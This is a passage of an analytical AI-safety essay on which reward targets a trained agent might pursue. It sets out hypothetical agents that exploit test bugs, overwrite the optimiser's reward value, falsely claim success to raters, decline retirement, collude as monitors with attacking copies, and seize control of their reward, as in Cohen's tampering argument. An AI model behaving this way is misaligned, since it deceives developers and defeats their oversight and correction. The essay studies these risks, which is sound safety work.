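A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong tentatively estimates that if a model released in the near future is one of these kinds of reward-seeker, there is a 55% chance that it seeks reward only on the episode. The analysis puts the chance that it seeks reward beyond the episode at 25% with goal-guarding and 20% without. These figures are judgements, not experimental measurements. They assume that near-future models won't be very good at goal-guarding, that a model's self-image is easy to change, and that some training episodes will affect others. If companies isolated nearly all episodes from one another, there would be less reason to consider on-episode seekers the most likely.

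*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that people who saw o3's reasoning from the end of its capability training often concluded that it was just an on-episode reward-seeker, and so worried less about it. The post argues that the correct conclusion is "we can't tell what it is". OpenAI's measure of reward-seeking also can't show whether a model is an on-episode reward-seeker, because it counts a model that pleases its grader to gain influence later.

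### The score it will get and the score it would get

Developers don't always grade everything a model does, so reward-seekers can differ even in what they want from a single episode. Carlsmith distinguishes an agent that wants the reward it will actually receive from one that wants the reward it would receive if developers selected the episode for grading.

Suppose the agent can choose between two ways of doing a task. Option A would earn a score of 0.8 but has a 10% chance of being graded. Option B would earn 0.6 and has a 50% chance of being graded, perhaps because it looks unusual enough to attract a reviewer. An agent that wants actual reward, and counts an ungraded attempt as zero, compares 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and takes B. An agent that wants conditional reward, meaning the score it would get if graded, compares 0.8 with 0.6 and takes A.

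We might expect training to favour the conditional agent, since only graded attempts lead to updates. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts with each option, and developers grade 100 of the A attempts and 500 of the B attempts and discard the rest. The graded attempts score 0.63 on average, with each graded A about 0.17 above that and each graded B about 0.03 below. The updates make A more likely, even though B brings in far more total reward.

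But this result depends on subtracting the average. The simplest method doesn't do this, and gives each graded attempt a push in proportion to its score. The B attempts then get a combined push of 500 × 0.6 = 300 and the A attempts get 100 × 0.8 = 80, so B becomes more likely at A's expense. The case for the conditional agent is therefore strongest for methods that compare graded attempts with one another, as language model training commonly does.

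The actual-reward agent also needs to know what an ungraded attempt is worth. If the developers subtracted 1 from every score, A would earn −0.2 when graded and B −0.4. The expected rewards would be −0.02 for A and −0.20 for B, so the agent would switch to A. Developers often shift scores like this because only the differences between them affect training. The conditional agent would choose A either way.

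"Conditional on grading" can also mean two things. Suppose developers truthfully tell a model that they will train on its work only if it misbehaves badly. If the model assumes that this episode will be graded and works out what else must be true, it will conclude that it must have misbehaved, and may do so. If it instead works out what score each answer would get if someone graded it anyway, it will behave well. Misbehaviour that gets into the training data will earn a low score, so updates that compare scores should favour the second way of reasoning. But training may not correct the first quickly if few models ever face this situation.

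### Old graders and imaginary graders

Suppose a company replaces its reward model each spring. The 2023 model rewarded short code, and the 2024 model rewards code with many comments. Carlsmith distinguishes between an agent that wants high reward from a fixed process, such as the 2023 model that trained it, and an agent that wants high reward from whatever process will actually judge it. In 2024, the first agent keeps writing short code, while the second starts adding comments.

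An agent has a reason to interfere with the choice of grader, for example by swapping its reward model for a more lenient one, only if it seeks reward from whichever grader is currently in use. Carlsmith thinks this kind of agent is more likely, because a model that keeps writing for an old grader will lose reward and updates will correct it. That correction stops when training ends, after which a model can keep writing for an old grader indefinitely.

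Carlsmith also distinguishes between agents that want a good verdict from a concrete judge, which actually runs somewhere, and agents that want one from a hypothetical judge. The hypothetical judge might be an imagined panel of careful reviewers. It might also be an old reward model that the company has deleted, so an agent aiming at a fixed process can end up aiming at a judge that no longer exists. An agent with a concrete judge has an obvious reason to interfere with it. How an agent with a hypothetical judge would behave is much less clear, although he doesn't assume that it would be harmless.

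Meinke thinks such an agent could behave perfectly well. When there is no grader, it might ask what a good reward model would reward. Its behavior then depends largely on the grader it imagines, as it did in the repository with the faulty test.

### When nobody grades the answer

These distinctions matter most after release. The table shows what four agents might do when asked for a recipe if they were sure nobody would score the conversation.

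| What the agent wants | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Its actual reward on this episode | Has no preference between answers, unless it can get someone to grade the conversation |
| The reward it would get if someone graded this episode | Writes the recipe that the current grader would score highest |
| A high score from last year's grader | Writes the recipe that last year's grader would have liked |
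| High reward for all copies | Avoids anything that would lower the scores of copies still in training |

If the first agent counts a graded answer as better than an ungraded one, its main aim in every conversation after release should be to persuade the developers to add that conversation to the training data. People would probably notice, and no one has reported a model that mainly pursues this aim. Training could also remove the habit if pursuing it lowered the model's score.

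The conditional agent is easier to understand, since companies can train on random samples of real conversations. When they do, "the score this would get if someone picked it" has a clear meaning for an ordinary chat, and a model can reasonably guess the score. The meaning becomes unclear in stranger situations, such as when a model has copied itself to another company's computers and its original developer no longer exists. There would then be no selection process and no particular grader to determine the score.

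Redwood Research also distinguishes fitness-seekers by how much weight they give to reward when they doubt that they are in training. A conditioning fitness-seeker acts as if it were in training, however strong the evidence against this. It imagines the most likely way it could still be in training and behaves accordingly. A non-conditioning one gives reward less weight as training seems less likely, which leaves more room for its other motives.

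Suppose a model's desire for a good score has a strength of 10 when it is certain it is in training, and its desire to help the user always has a strength of 2. If the model thinks there is a 5% chance that it is in training, the non-conditioning version gives the score a weight of 0.5, so its behaviour with users mostly reflects its other desire, which here is to help. The conditioning version still gives the score a weight of 10, so its users would see the same behaviour as its graders did, whether or not that was good for them.

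Training somewhat favors the conditioning version, because a model that wrongly believes it has been released may relax and lose reward. Redwood Research thinks this pressure may be weak. If actual release makes the model more confident that it has been released than it ever was in training, then training never tested what it does at that level of confidence.

In a later essay, Redwood Research says that it is quite underdetermined what a reward-seeker does once it has striking evidence that there is no reward. The model might act as though it were still in training, fall back on other motives, or reflect on what it wants and reach an unexpected conclusion. Redwood suggests giving models deliberately trained to seek reward strong evidence that they aren't in training and observing what they do.

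A company could avoid the problem by continuing to train the model on its real work, so that reward in deployment has a definite meaning. But Redwood Research warns that if the company scores each action by its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment, the model may come to regard the whole deployment as one episode. An on-episode reward-seeker could then care about months of work by many copies.

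### Scores that arrive later

A reward can also arrive long after the work it is for. Suppose the calendar repair gets its score of 1.3 in March, so that training can continue without delay. In June a customer reports that the program is wrong about 2100, so the developers lower the score to 0.6 and train on the transcript again. The incentivized episode for that repair then lasts until June, even though the agent stopped working in March.

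This doesn't make the agent a beyond-episode seeker. The June correction is still a reward for the actions in March, so an agent can care about it without caring about any other episode. An agent that wants reward for other copies may have a broader aim, even if all those copies receive their rewards today.

Whether an agent would respond to later corrections to its scores probably depends on how common they were in its training. If developers regularly revised scores after a few months, code that kept working would get better final scores than code that only passed the first tests, and training would favour an agent that thinks about the later score. If developers never revised a score, an agent that wants the first score and an agent that wants the final one would have earned the same rewards, so it would be hard to tell from the training which one a model will resemble.

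An agent that wants the final score could accept a low score now for a chance to gain control of the record and change it later. Training that uses the first score would penalize this plan before it could succeed. It's unclear when a score becomes final, because anyone with access to the record could change it again.

The later reward might not come from the developers. Redwood Research considers a model that monitors another copy of itself for signs of an attack. If the attack succeeded, the attacker could easily give the monitor's old transcript a high score and train on it. A monitor that wanted reward whenever it came might therefore let the attack through without any explicit offer, while one that cared only about reward in the near future would not have this reason to do so. Redwood Research is uncertain how seriously to take this possibility, but it suggests that developers could avoid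 storing the monitor's transcripts to prevent later training on them. An attacker might still find a more difficult way to reward the monitor.

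## What each target predicts in the same situations

Seven versions of the calendar agent, each wanting a different target and nothing else, would submit the same repair on most coding tasks, because correct code also earns reward. They would behave differently only when an agent can get one target without getting the others.

Suppose each agent has to repair the February bug, and its best honest attempt passes nine of the ten hidden tests. The remaining fault concerns the year 2100, and the agent has no time left to fix it. The agent then meets one of these situations:

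- The test program has a bug of its own. If the code it is testing exits early, it reports ten passes.
- The agent can edit the log where engineers track scores, which the optimiser doesn't read.
- The agent can edit the value that the optimiser does read.
- A person rates the agent's closing message, and this rating replaces the tests. The rater can't check the code, and would give 0.8 to a message claiming that the calendar is right for every year and 0.5 to one admitting that it is wrong about 2100.
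- A user asks for the repair after release, and the agent knows that nobody will grade it.
- The developers truthfully offer to record the maximum score of 1 for this episode if the agent stops work immediately, after which they will retire the model. If it refuses, they will grade its work as usual.

The table assumes that each agent understands the training system and can carry out its plans. The first five agents care only about the current episode. The influence-seeker wants its tendencies to survive into the released model, and the last agent wants reward for every copy of the model. A letter marks an entry that depends on a further assumption: C for what the agent knows or can do, T for what it believes about the developers, such as whether they keep promises or look for cheating, and S for the target's scope, meaning which version of it the agent wants.

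| Target | Bug in the test program | Editable log | Editable optimiser's value | Believable false answer | Ungraded task | Maximum now, then retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored number | Exits early | Leaves it (C, S) | Overwrites it (S) | Claims success | No preference (S) | Accepts (T) |
| Grader's verdict | Exits early (S) | Leaves it | Leaves it (S) | Claims success | Writes for the usual grader (S) | Declines (S) |
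| Human approval | Honest repair (S) | Leaves it (S) | Leaves it | Claims success (S) | Pleases the user | Declines (S) |
| Intended outcome | Honest repair | Leaves it | Leaves it (S) | Admits the fault | Honest repair | Declines |
| Return on the action | Exits early | Leaves it (C) | Overwrites it (S) | Claims success | No preference (S) | Accepts (T) |
| Influence | Exits early (T) | Leaves it (T) | Overwrites it (T) | Claims success (T) | Good work, to stay in use | Declines |
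| Beyond-episode reward | Exits early (T) | Leaves it (T) | Overwrites it (T) | Claims success (T) | Protects other copies' scores (S) | Declines (S) |

### Cheating the tests and editing the numbers

The bug in the test program gives some agents a reason to exit early because honest work gets only 0.9. Exiting early raises the verdict, the stored number and the return to 1, so the agents that want those things do it, except a verdict-seeker that imagines a careful reviewer behind the tests. If the agent could easily write a fully correct calendar, that would also get ten passes, and an agent that wanted the verdict would have no reason to prefer either the correct code or the wrong code.

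The approval-seeker exits early if the person will see only a report of ten passes, but not if the person will open the calendar and find that it doesn't run. The influence-seeker and the beyond-episode seeker exit early only if they expect developers not to notice, since developers who noticed might retrain the model or fix the bug.

No agent in the table edits the log, but the top row assumes that the agent wants a high number in the optimiser's copy. An agent that wanted the log to show a high value would edit it, and one that didn't know which file the optimiser reads might edit both. An influence-seeker would also have reason to edit the log if it thought the developers used the log to choose which version to release.

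An agent that wants the developers' approval might also make the edit. Redwood Research describes an AI that wants above all for things to look good to its developers, and for them never to notice anything that would make them want to fix it. That agent would care more about the engineers' chart than about the number that changes its weights.

If agents can edit the value that the optimiser reads, one that wants this value to be high will overwrite it. The verdict-seeker gains nothing by doing so, because its code still fails a test. An agent that wants working calendars also gains nothing, unless it cares about calendars it might repair in future and wants to keep training from changing its aims.

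The return-seeker overwrites the value because every action's return includes the single final score. If the episode had several rewards, its choice would depend on which of them it could edit. Suppose an agent is about to take its third action and can change only the reward for the first, from 1 to 100. The edit adds 99 to the episode's total but nothing to the third action's return, so an agent that wants a high total makes the edit, while a return-seeker has no reason to.

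The agents that overwrite the value might also do it differently. Mallen points out that an on-episode reward-seeker may not worry much about getting caught, because the current episode is its only chance to get reward and it doesn't care what happens afterward. An influence-seeker should avoid arousing suspicion, so it might enter a believable 0.95, while the reward-seeker might enter the largest number the program accepts.

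### Answers, ungraded work and the offer

Six of the seven agents tell the rater that the calendar is right for every year. Most of them do so because 0.8 is more than 0.5. The approval-seeker does so because the rater will be happier, but it would admit the fault if it wanted approval that would survive a full inspection. The influence-seeker and the beyond-episode seeker would also admit it if they expected a customer's complaint about 2100 to reach the developers.

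The definitions give the least guidance on the ungraded task. As with the recipe, an agent that wants a high stored number or a high return on its actions has no reason to prefer one repair to another, unless it wants the score it would get if someone graded the repair.

Targets that come earlier in the chain from work to update are easier to apply in deployment. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that an aim such as "code passes test cases" will carry over easily, since the agent can still consider whether its code would pass. The approval-seeker still has a user to please. According to the same essay, an influence-seeker may act on the possibility that it is in training or make sure its behaviour looks good enough for the company to keep using it. Either would probably produce a decent calendar.

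The verdict-seeker's entry is less certain than it looks. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a 2026 list of research questions from the team behind the contrastive-belief experiments, suggests that a model might learn that graders check for different things in different kinds of task. Its behaviour on an ungraded task would then depend on which kind the task resembled. A request for a calendar repair looks like a coding exercise, so the model would write code to pass a test suite. It's much harder to predict what it would do with a request unlike anything it had practised.

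Agents that want a number in the right place accept the offer of maximum reward. The verdict-seeker declines because the developers would record a 1 without judging any work, though it would accept if it regarded their award as a verdict. The agent that wants a working calendar declines because it would have to stop before the calendar was fixed. The approval-seeker probably declines too, since the user would not get the repair, but it might accept if it cared about the developers' approval and thought they hoped it would say yes.

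The agent also has to trust the offer to accept it. Mallen thinks that an AI may well not believe such an offer, because the developers could interrupt it as soon as it did something undesirable and train against that behavior. Suppose the agent expects a score of 0.9 for honest work and 0 if the offer is a trick. If the developers offer a score of 1, accepting is better only if the agent is more than 90% confident that they mean it. If they offer 10, it needs to be only more than 9% confident. So even an agent that wants only the stored number could refuse.

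The influence-seeker declines whether or not it trusts the developers, because accepting leads to retirement if the offer is honest and to retraining if it is a trick. The beyond-episode seeker would gain 0.1 reward now by accepting but lose whatever the model's copies would have earned later. It might accept if it counted the company's next model as one of its copies, since that model would keep earning reward.

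### Which agents look alike

In several of these situations, we can learn very little about an agent's target from its behaviour. Every agent in the table leaves the log alone, so an untouched log rules out only an agent that wants a high number in the log. A false claim to the rater rules out only the agent that wants the intended outcome. Exiting early is compatible with five of the targets, and also with a habit that isn't aimed at reward, if early exits happened to score well in training.

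If we set the marked assumptions aside, two of the situations together are much more informative than either alone:

| | Accepts maximum reward and retirement | Declines |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the optimiser's value | Stored number, return on the action | Influence, beyond-episode reward |
| Leaves it alone | None of the seven | Grader's verdict, human approval, intended outcome |

When the test program has a bug, the verdict-seeker would act differently from the agents that want approval or a working calendar. When the rater can't check the code, the agent that wants approval would act differently from the one that wants a working calendar.

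Two pairs of agents would still need to be distinguished. Telling the return-seeker from the agent that wants the stored number requires an episode with more than one reward, as in the example where only the first reward is editable. The developers could separate the influence-seeker from the beyond-episode seeker by changing the offer to maximum reward for every copy, past and future, in exchange for retiring the model. An influence-seeker should still refuse, while an agent that wanted only its copies' rewards should now accept.

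This works only for idealised agents that trust the developers and know what they are doing. A distrustful agent that wants the stored number would overwrite it and decline the offer, which puts it in the same cell as the influence-seeker. The helper with a mistaken idea of what users want would exit early like the verdict-seeker, at least until the developers convinced it that they don't want this.

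The table also can't show whether an agent wants its target for its own sake. An agent that wanted good verdicts only to avoid retraining would exit early, just as the ordinary verdict-seeker does. If the developers convinced both agents that they would never be trained again, the first would lose its reason to exit early, while the ordinary verdict-seeker would still do so.

A prediction that "a reward-seeker would do this" is hard to use until we know which reward is meant. Calling an agent a reward-seeker doesn't tell us whether it will tamper with the optimiser's value, or whether it will take a maximum score and be retired. If an agent understands that it could tamper and declines, that is good evidence that it doesn't want the stored number, but hardly any evidence that it doesn't want the grader's verdict.

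### Mallen's table of idealised types

Mallen's own table, in Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers, compares idealised types by whether developers are likely to notice them, whether they have reason to undermine later versions of the model, whether they would collude with another copy they were monitoring, and how likely they are to seize power. On whether developers would notice, he predicts that a reward-seeker accepts an honest offer of maximum reward and an influence-seeker declines, which agrees with the entries above for the stored number and for influence.

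However, his reward-seeker can want either the reward variable or a high score from the reward model, and these goals can lead to different behavior when the value is writable or someone offers free reward. His prediction about the offer follows directly if the agent wants the variable, but less clearly if it wants its work to score well, because a maximum that someone sets by hand isn't a score for any work.

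Suppose, following Mallen's monitoring question, that the agent has to report whether another copy of itself cheated on the calendar. An on-episode reward-seeker doesn't care what happens to the other copy, and it risks a low score if it hides the cheating and the developers later train on that example, so it should report the cheating. But Mallen thinks it plausibly wouldn't report cheating too subtle for the developers to recognise, because it wouldn't expect any reward for doing so. An agent that wanted accurate reports would report the cheating in both cases.

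Real models probably won't have a single aim, and Mallen also estimates how much a small added desire for long-term power would change each of his answers. He expects it to have little effect on whether an agent takes the offer, because the immediate reward is large. But he thinks it could greatly affect whether the agent undermines later models, because the agent may be able to do that while giving up almost no reward.

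The same reasoning applies to the calendar agents. Suppose an agent gives its score a weight of 100, and satisfying a side motive is worth 1 point to it. Accepting the offer raises its score by 0.1, which is worth 10 points, so the side motive can't change its decision. Editing the log doesn't affect its score, so the side motive determines whether it does that. If honest work already earned a score of 0.999, accepting the offer would be worth only 0.1 points, and the side motive would determine that decision too. Mallen's claim that small motives don't affect the agent's response to the offer therefore holds only when the maximum score is well above what the agent can earn by working.

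## Why training data cannot tell the targets apart

On most coding tasks, developers who look only at scores can't tell which of the seven calendar agents they have. An agent that tried to infer its own aim from its scores would have the same difficulty. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would interfere with its own reward. Cohen explained the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and defended its assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

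### The box and the camera

Cohen imagines a magic box with a screen that accurately shows how good the world is, as a fraction between 0 and 1 of how good it could be. This sets aside the problem of badly chosen rewards, because the designers reward exactly what they want. They point a camera at the screen, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as its reward. Nobody can write a program that models the real world, so the agent has to learn how its actions affect the number.

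At least two explanations of the reward fit everything the agent has seen. On the box hypothesis, the reward is the number on the screen, so the agent gets more of it by improving the world. On the camera hypothesis, the reward is the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, because the screen is further from the agent's computation than the camera's view is. A third possibility is that the reward is whatever number travels down the wire to the computer. All three predict the past equally well as long as nothing has come between the screen and the agent.

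The agent can learn more by interfering. Suppose the screen shows 0.4. The agent could leave everything alone, hold a paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the lens, or change the signal in the wire.

| What the agent does | Screen shows | Camera sees | Wire carries | Reward | Hypotheses that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Box, camera, wire |
| Holds up the paper | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Camera, wire |
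| Changes the signal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Wire |

The box hypothesis fails as soon as the agent holds the paper up to the camera. No experiment could rule out the camera hypothesis but not the box hypothesis, because the number on the screen reaches the agent only through the camera. After the test, an agent that wants reward should aim at the number in front of the camera and stop anyone from taking the paper away.

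Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent ends up behaving much like Cohen's when given a delusion box, but they defined it to maximise its input. Cohen's agent starts out undecided about its target and comes to behave this way by reasoning correctly from what it observes.

### Six assumptions

The conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen's essay restates. In slightly simplified form they are:

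1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It has no strong bias that rules out the camera hypothesis from the start.
4. The test is cheap according to both hypotheses.
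5. An agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument could rule out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker player in a game, if winning is possible.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to adopt the camera hypothesis, while 5 and 6 concern whether it can keep control of the camera afterwards. Cohen doesn't think a sheet of paper would be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. He finds the argument alarming because he expects the agent to secure its reward against them first.

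Cohen supports assumption 1 with an agent that faces a series of new video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use the first few attempts to find out what raises the score and the rest to raise it. Cohen considers this an answer to Turner, since such an agent is deliberately pursuing reward. He concedes that an agent trained only on chess could earn high rewards by trying to win. He would describe that agent as certain that reward comes from winning, but he accepts that "it just wants to win" describes the same agent.

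The video games show that some tasks require an agent to investigate how reward arises, but they don't quite show that the agent must then want reward regardless of how it arises. A player may discover that editing a saved file raises the score and still have no interest in raising it that way.

Cohen also rejects Turner's comparison with people. He points out that people have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that no reward in their own lifetime taught them, so it's unsurprising that they don't pursue reward at all costs. This objection is fair, but it doesn't fully apply to language models, which also acquire many of their tendencies before reinforcement learning begins.

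### One grading error

Unlike the magic box, real graders make mistakes, and those mistakes give an agent evidence about its target even if the agent never interferes with anything.

Suppose that, unlike in the original example, the calendar agent can see its rewards and infers its goal from them. It considers two hypotheses: that it earns reward for code that works (the outcome hypothesis), or for code that the grader passes (the grader hypothesis). At first it assigns 90% probability to the outcome hypothesis and 10% to the grader hypothesis.

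When code works and the grader passes it, both hypotheses predict the reward with certainty. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by 1, so the grader hypothesis stays at 10% no matter how many such episodes there are.

Then the tests pass a calendar that the agent knows is wrong about 2100, and the reward arrives anyway. The grader hypothesis predicted this with certainty. The outcome hypothesis gave only a 1% chance that the reward would follow the grader when the grader was wrong. The new probability of the grader hypothesis is

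(0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.10 / 0.109 ≈ 92%

A single grading mistake moved the probability to 92%, which ten million correct grades could not do. Fixing the tests afterwards doesn't change the probability, because both hypotheses predict the later correct grades equally well.

If the reward is whatever the grader gives, it can't follow the truth when the grader is wrong. Grading errors therefore always count against the outcome hypothesis, and no grade can move the agent toward it.

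How much the grader's mistakes count as evidence depends on how well the outcome hypothesis predicted them. If it had predicted that the tests would pass half of all calendars with this fault, the same mistake would raise the probability of the grader hypothesis only to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%. If it had predicted the mistake with certainty, the probability would not change. But a hypothesis that includes a list of the grader's blind spots takes longer to state, so an agent that favours short hypotheses will give it a lower prior probability.

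Even an agent that believed this longer hypothesis might not write good calendar programs. If it maximises predicted reward, it will submit the faulty program whenever that is easier, because it predicts the program will pass the tests. It would correct the program only if it treated reward as evidence about something else it cared about, as in de Font Reaulx's evidential view.

Grading errors also don't help an agent tell whether its target is the grader's verdict or the stored number. When the tests wrongly pass a calendar, the verdict is a pass and the optimiser's copy records a pass. The two differ only if someone changes the number and leaves the verdict alone, so an agent that never sees or attempts tampering has no evidence about which one is its target.

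### Equal behaviour, equal reinforcement

The Bayesian argument is about an agent that infers its goal. A language model's weights don't contain probabilities of 10% and 90% that someone could look up, and the real calendar agent never sees its score. For a network shaped by training updates, the corresponding claim is that those updates can't favour one of two policies that behave identically in training.

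Suppose two networks would choose the same actions in every training situation. They earn the same scores, and their attempts have the same advantages, so training reinforces the same actions equally in both. Their weights may change differently, since ∇ log π depends on how a network computes its choices, but the scores favour neither network.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make this point about learning systems in general. A scoring function evaluates a network's outputs on the training data, so two settings of the weights can both score well there and behave differently elsewhere. The network's inductive biases, together with chance factors such as its random starting weights, determine which setting training produces.

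In their abstract example, one very capable system does the task as its designers intended, while another equally wants something else but knows people may shut it down if it behaves badly. The two behave identically throughout training, even with a perfect scoring function.

Grading errors also favour following the grader in this setting, but they work differently. Suppose 10 of 1,000 coding tasks have faulty tests, and the model makes eight attempts at each task. On a faulty task, four attempts satisfy the tests and score 1, while four do what the user asked and score 0. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. On the other 990 tasks, satisfying the tests and doing what the user asked lead to the same code. All the training pressure that distinguishes the two aims therefore comes from the 1% of tasks with faulty tests, and it favours satisfying the tests.

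The Bayesian agent updates most on the most surprising mistakes, whereas a network changes by a small step each time, so a single mistake has little effect on it and a common kind of mistake has a large one. The network may also learn only the particular mistake, such as ignoring century years, rather than a general aim of satisfying tests.

Cohen's agent also differs from a trained network in how it learns about tampering. It holds up the paper on purpose to find out the answer, whereas a network learns about tampering in training only if some attempt tampers. If none does, the updates don't favor either the verdict or the stored number as the network's target.

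### Coins, walls and spheres

CoinRun is the best-known demonstration that a network can earn its reward perfectly in training and still learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used a version of the game in which a program generates new levels, so an agent can't memorise a route. The agent starts at the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin from its usual place beside the right-hand wall to random spots, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran right as before.

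An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so a success rate alone can mislead. The later experiment *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and then moved the coin. The agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference could come from greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from having partly learned to want coins. When the trained agent missed the coin, it carried on past it to the right.

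In training, the coin also marked the position of the end wall, so the agent could have learned "go to the wall" instead of "get the coin" or "go right". To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The critic, the agent's value function, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The same rewards had trained the policy and the critic to track different things, neither of which was the coin. This is striking because the critic, unlike the policy, learns directly from the reward numbers.

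In another test, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards were consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape.

In all of these cases the training data fit both targets equally well, but a network can also learn the wrong aim when the data do contain a clue. In one maze, the researchers placed cheese at random within a region in the top right-hand corner. The agent kept using the corner as its guide until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a small grid where an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one when a monster hit it. Shields gave protection but no points. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes.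 After the monsters had gone, it still spent time collecting shields and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. Only apples had earned it points in training, but confusing them with shields had barely reduced its score.

Their most interesting example for Cohen's argument is an agent that can see its own past reward. It has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with a point for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes went first, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could see the penalties it was receiving.

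A good Bayesian would have dropped "follow the partner" after a penalty or two. In the interview, Cohen attributes failures of this general kind to agents that aren't open-minded enough, and he expects such agents to be less capable. He may be right about future agents, but the sphere experiment shows that a network that observes its reward won't necessarily use it to revise its aim. The experiment is weak evidence about language models, which can reason explicitly about why a score was low.

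This sort of mistake can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues about expressions with two unknown values. In each, the model's replies were a question about each value, followed by the answer. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output "What's 6?"

Their examples show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how often, because they designed many of the examples to produce it. The experiments also compare one outcome with another, such as a coin with a direction or apples with shields, and none of the agents had any reason to think about a grader. Applying these results to reward-seeking is an analogy, which Højmark and colleagues draw explicitly when they describe the reward process as another proxy that a model may learn to track.

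Shah and colleagues imagine a case closer to reward-seeking, in which a coding model trained on programmers' judgements comes to want people to click the "merge" button that accepts its code. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code, so nobody notices what it wants. With real models, it can be hard to tell what training rewarded, even afterwards. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned "be informative" from harmless questions and applied it too widely. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the raters might have preferred that answer.

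### What designers can add

Adding training cases in which the targets differ can help. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent sought the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. But designers have to think of a difference before they can train on it.

During the interview, one of the hosts suggested doing the same for the camera. The designers could hold up a sheet of paper themselves during training and tell the agent that the resulting number doesn't count. Cohen replied that they would need some way to tell it, such as pressing a button. The camera hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which also fits all the training data. But it is a little more complicated, and he thinks enough additions like this might make it so unwieldy that an agent wouldn't consider it. He would like someone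 to investigate this.

The essay also considers other kinds of feedback. A person could rate imaginary histories of actions and observations. But if one history included hidden programs that made everything look normal, the rater would give it a high score, and the agent would learn to aim at whatever looks good to someone who sees only that record. Designers could also have the agent infer the goal from recordings of human behaviour. The agent might then conclude that the purpose of the behaviour was to get such recordings into its computer, though Cohen thinks an agent would be somewhat more likely to dismiss this idea from the start.

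Another reply is that an agent might, contrary to assumption 3, start out strongly favouring the intended outcome. Cohen agrees that this would happen in chess. "Reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory that involves a planet, a computer and a memory cell, so a chess agent would never test the alternative. But an agent that does useful work in the real world already needs to know about computers and cameras, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. A language model has read about graders and test suites, so the grader hypothesis should add little complexity for it too.

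Cohen estimates a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of the very advanced agents that developers run without trying to avoid the problem, and a 10% chance that it fails for at least 75% of them. He calls these estimates optimistic.

A strong leaning toward the outcome may also not last. Suppose the Bayesian calendar agent gives the grader hypothesis a probability of 1 in 10,000. One grading error of the same kind raises it to about 1%, a second to 50% and a third to 99%, provided each error is as unlikely as the first under the outcome hypothesis. A strong leaning therefore protects the outcome well only when the grader makes few unexpected mistakes.

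Assumption 4 may fail because the agent doesn't have long enough to benefit from the test. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per episode, the test uses up one episode, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10% probability. If that hypothesis is right, the agent can earn 1 per episode afterwards, a gain of 0.1. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for each remaining episode, so the test is worthwhile only if more than 90 episodes remain. An agent that cares about only the next five rewards should not run the test.

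The test is also useless to an agent that has stopped learning, since the result can't affect what it does. Cohen thinks few developers will give up either long-term planning or continued learning without a good reason. He also doubts that people could block every easy experiment open to a very advanced agent. That seems right for an agent with broad access to the world, but much less certain for a coding agent in a sealed container that finishes its work before anyone grades it.

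Finally, designers could leave the tie unresolved. Shah and colleagues discuss keeping many functions that fit the training data and asking a person whenever those functions give different answers. An agent like this would ask about the faulty test instead of choosing 28 or 29. It might also ask about nearly everything if it acted only when all the functions gave the same answer.

### Pairs that stay together

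Added data can separate some targets and not others.

| Two aims | What would separate them | Possible without tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| Code that works, or code that passes the present tests | Tasks where the tests are wrong and a better check corrects the score | Yes |
| Code that works, or code that passes every check the developers make | Mistakes that every check misses | Yes, but they reward passing the checks |
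| High total reward, or high return on each action | Episodes where an action changes a score that its own return leaves out | Yes |
| Reward for this attempt, or for every copy | Tasks where one copy can help another at its own expense | Yes |
| The grader's verdict, or the stored number | Changes to the number that leave the verdict alone | No |
| Good work for its own sake, or good work to avoid retraining | Tasks that the agent is sure nobody will grade | Only if the agent is mistaken |

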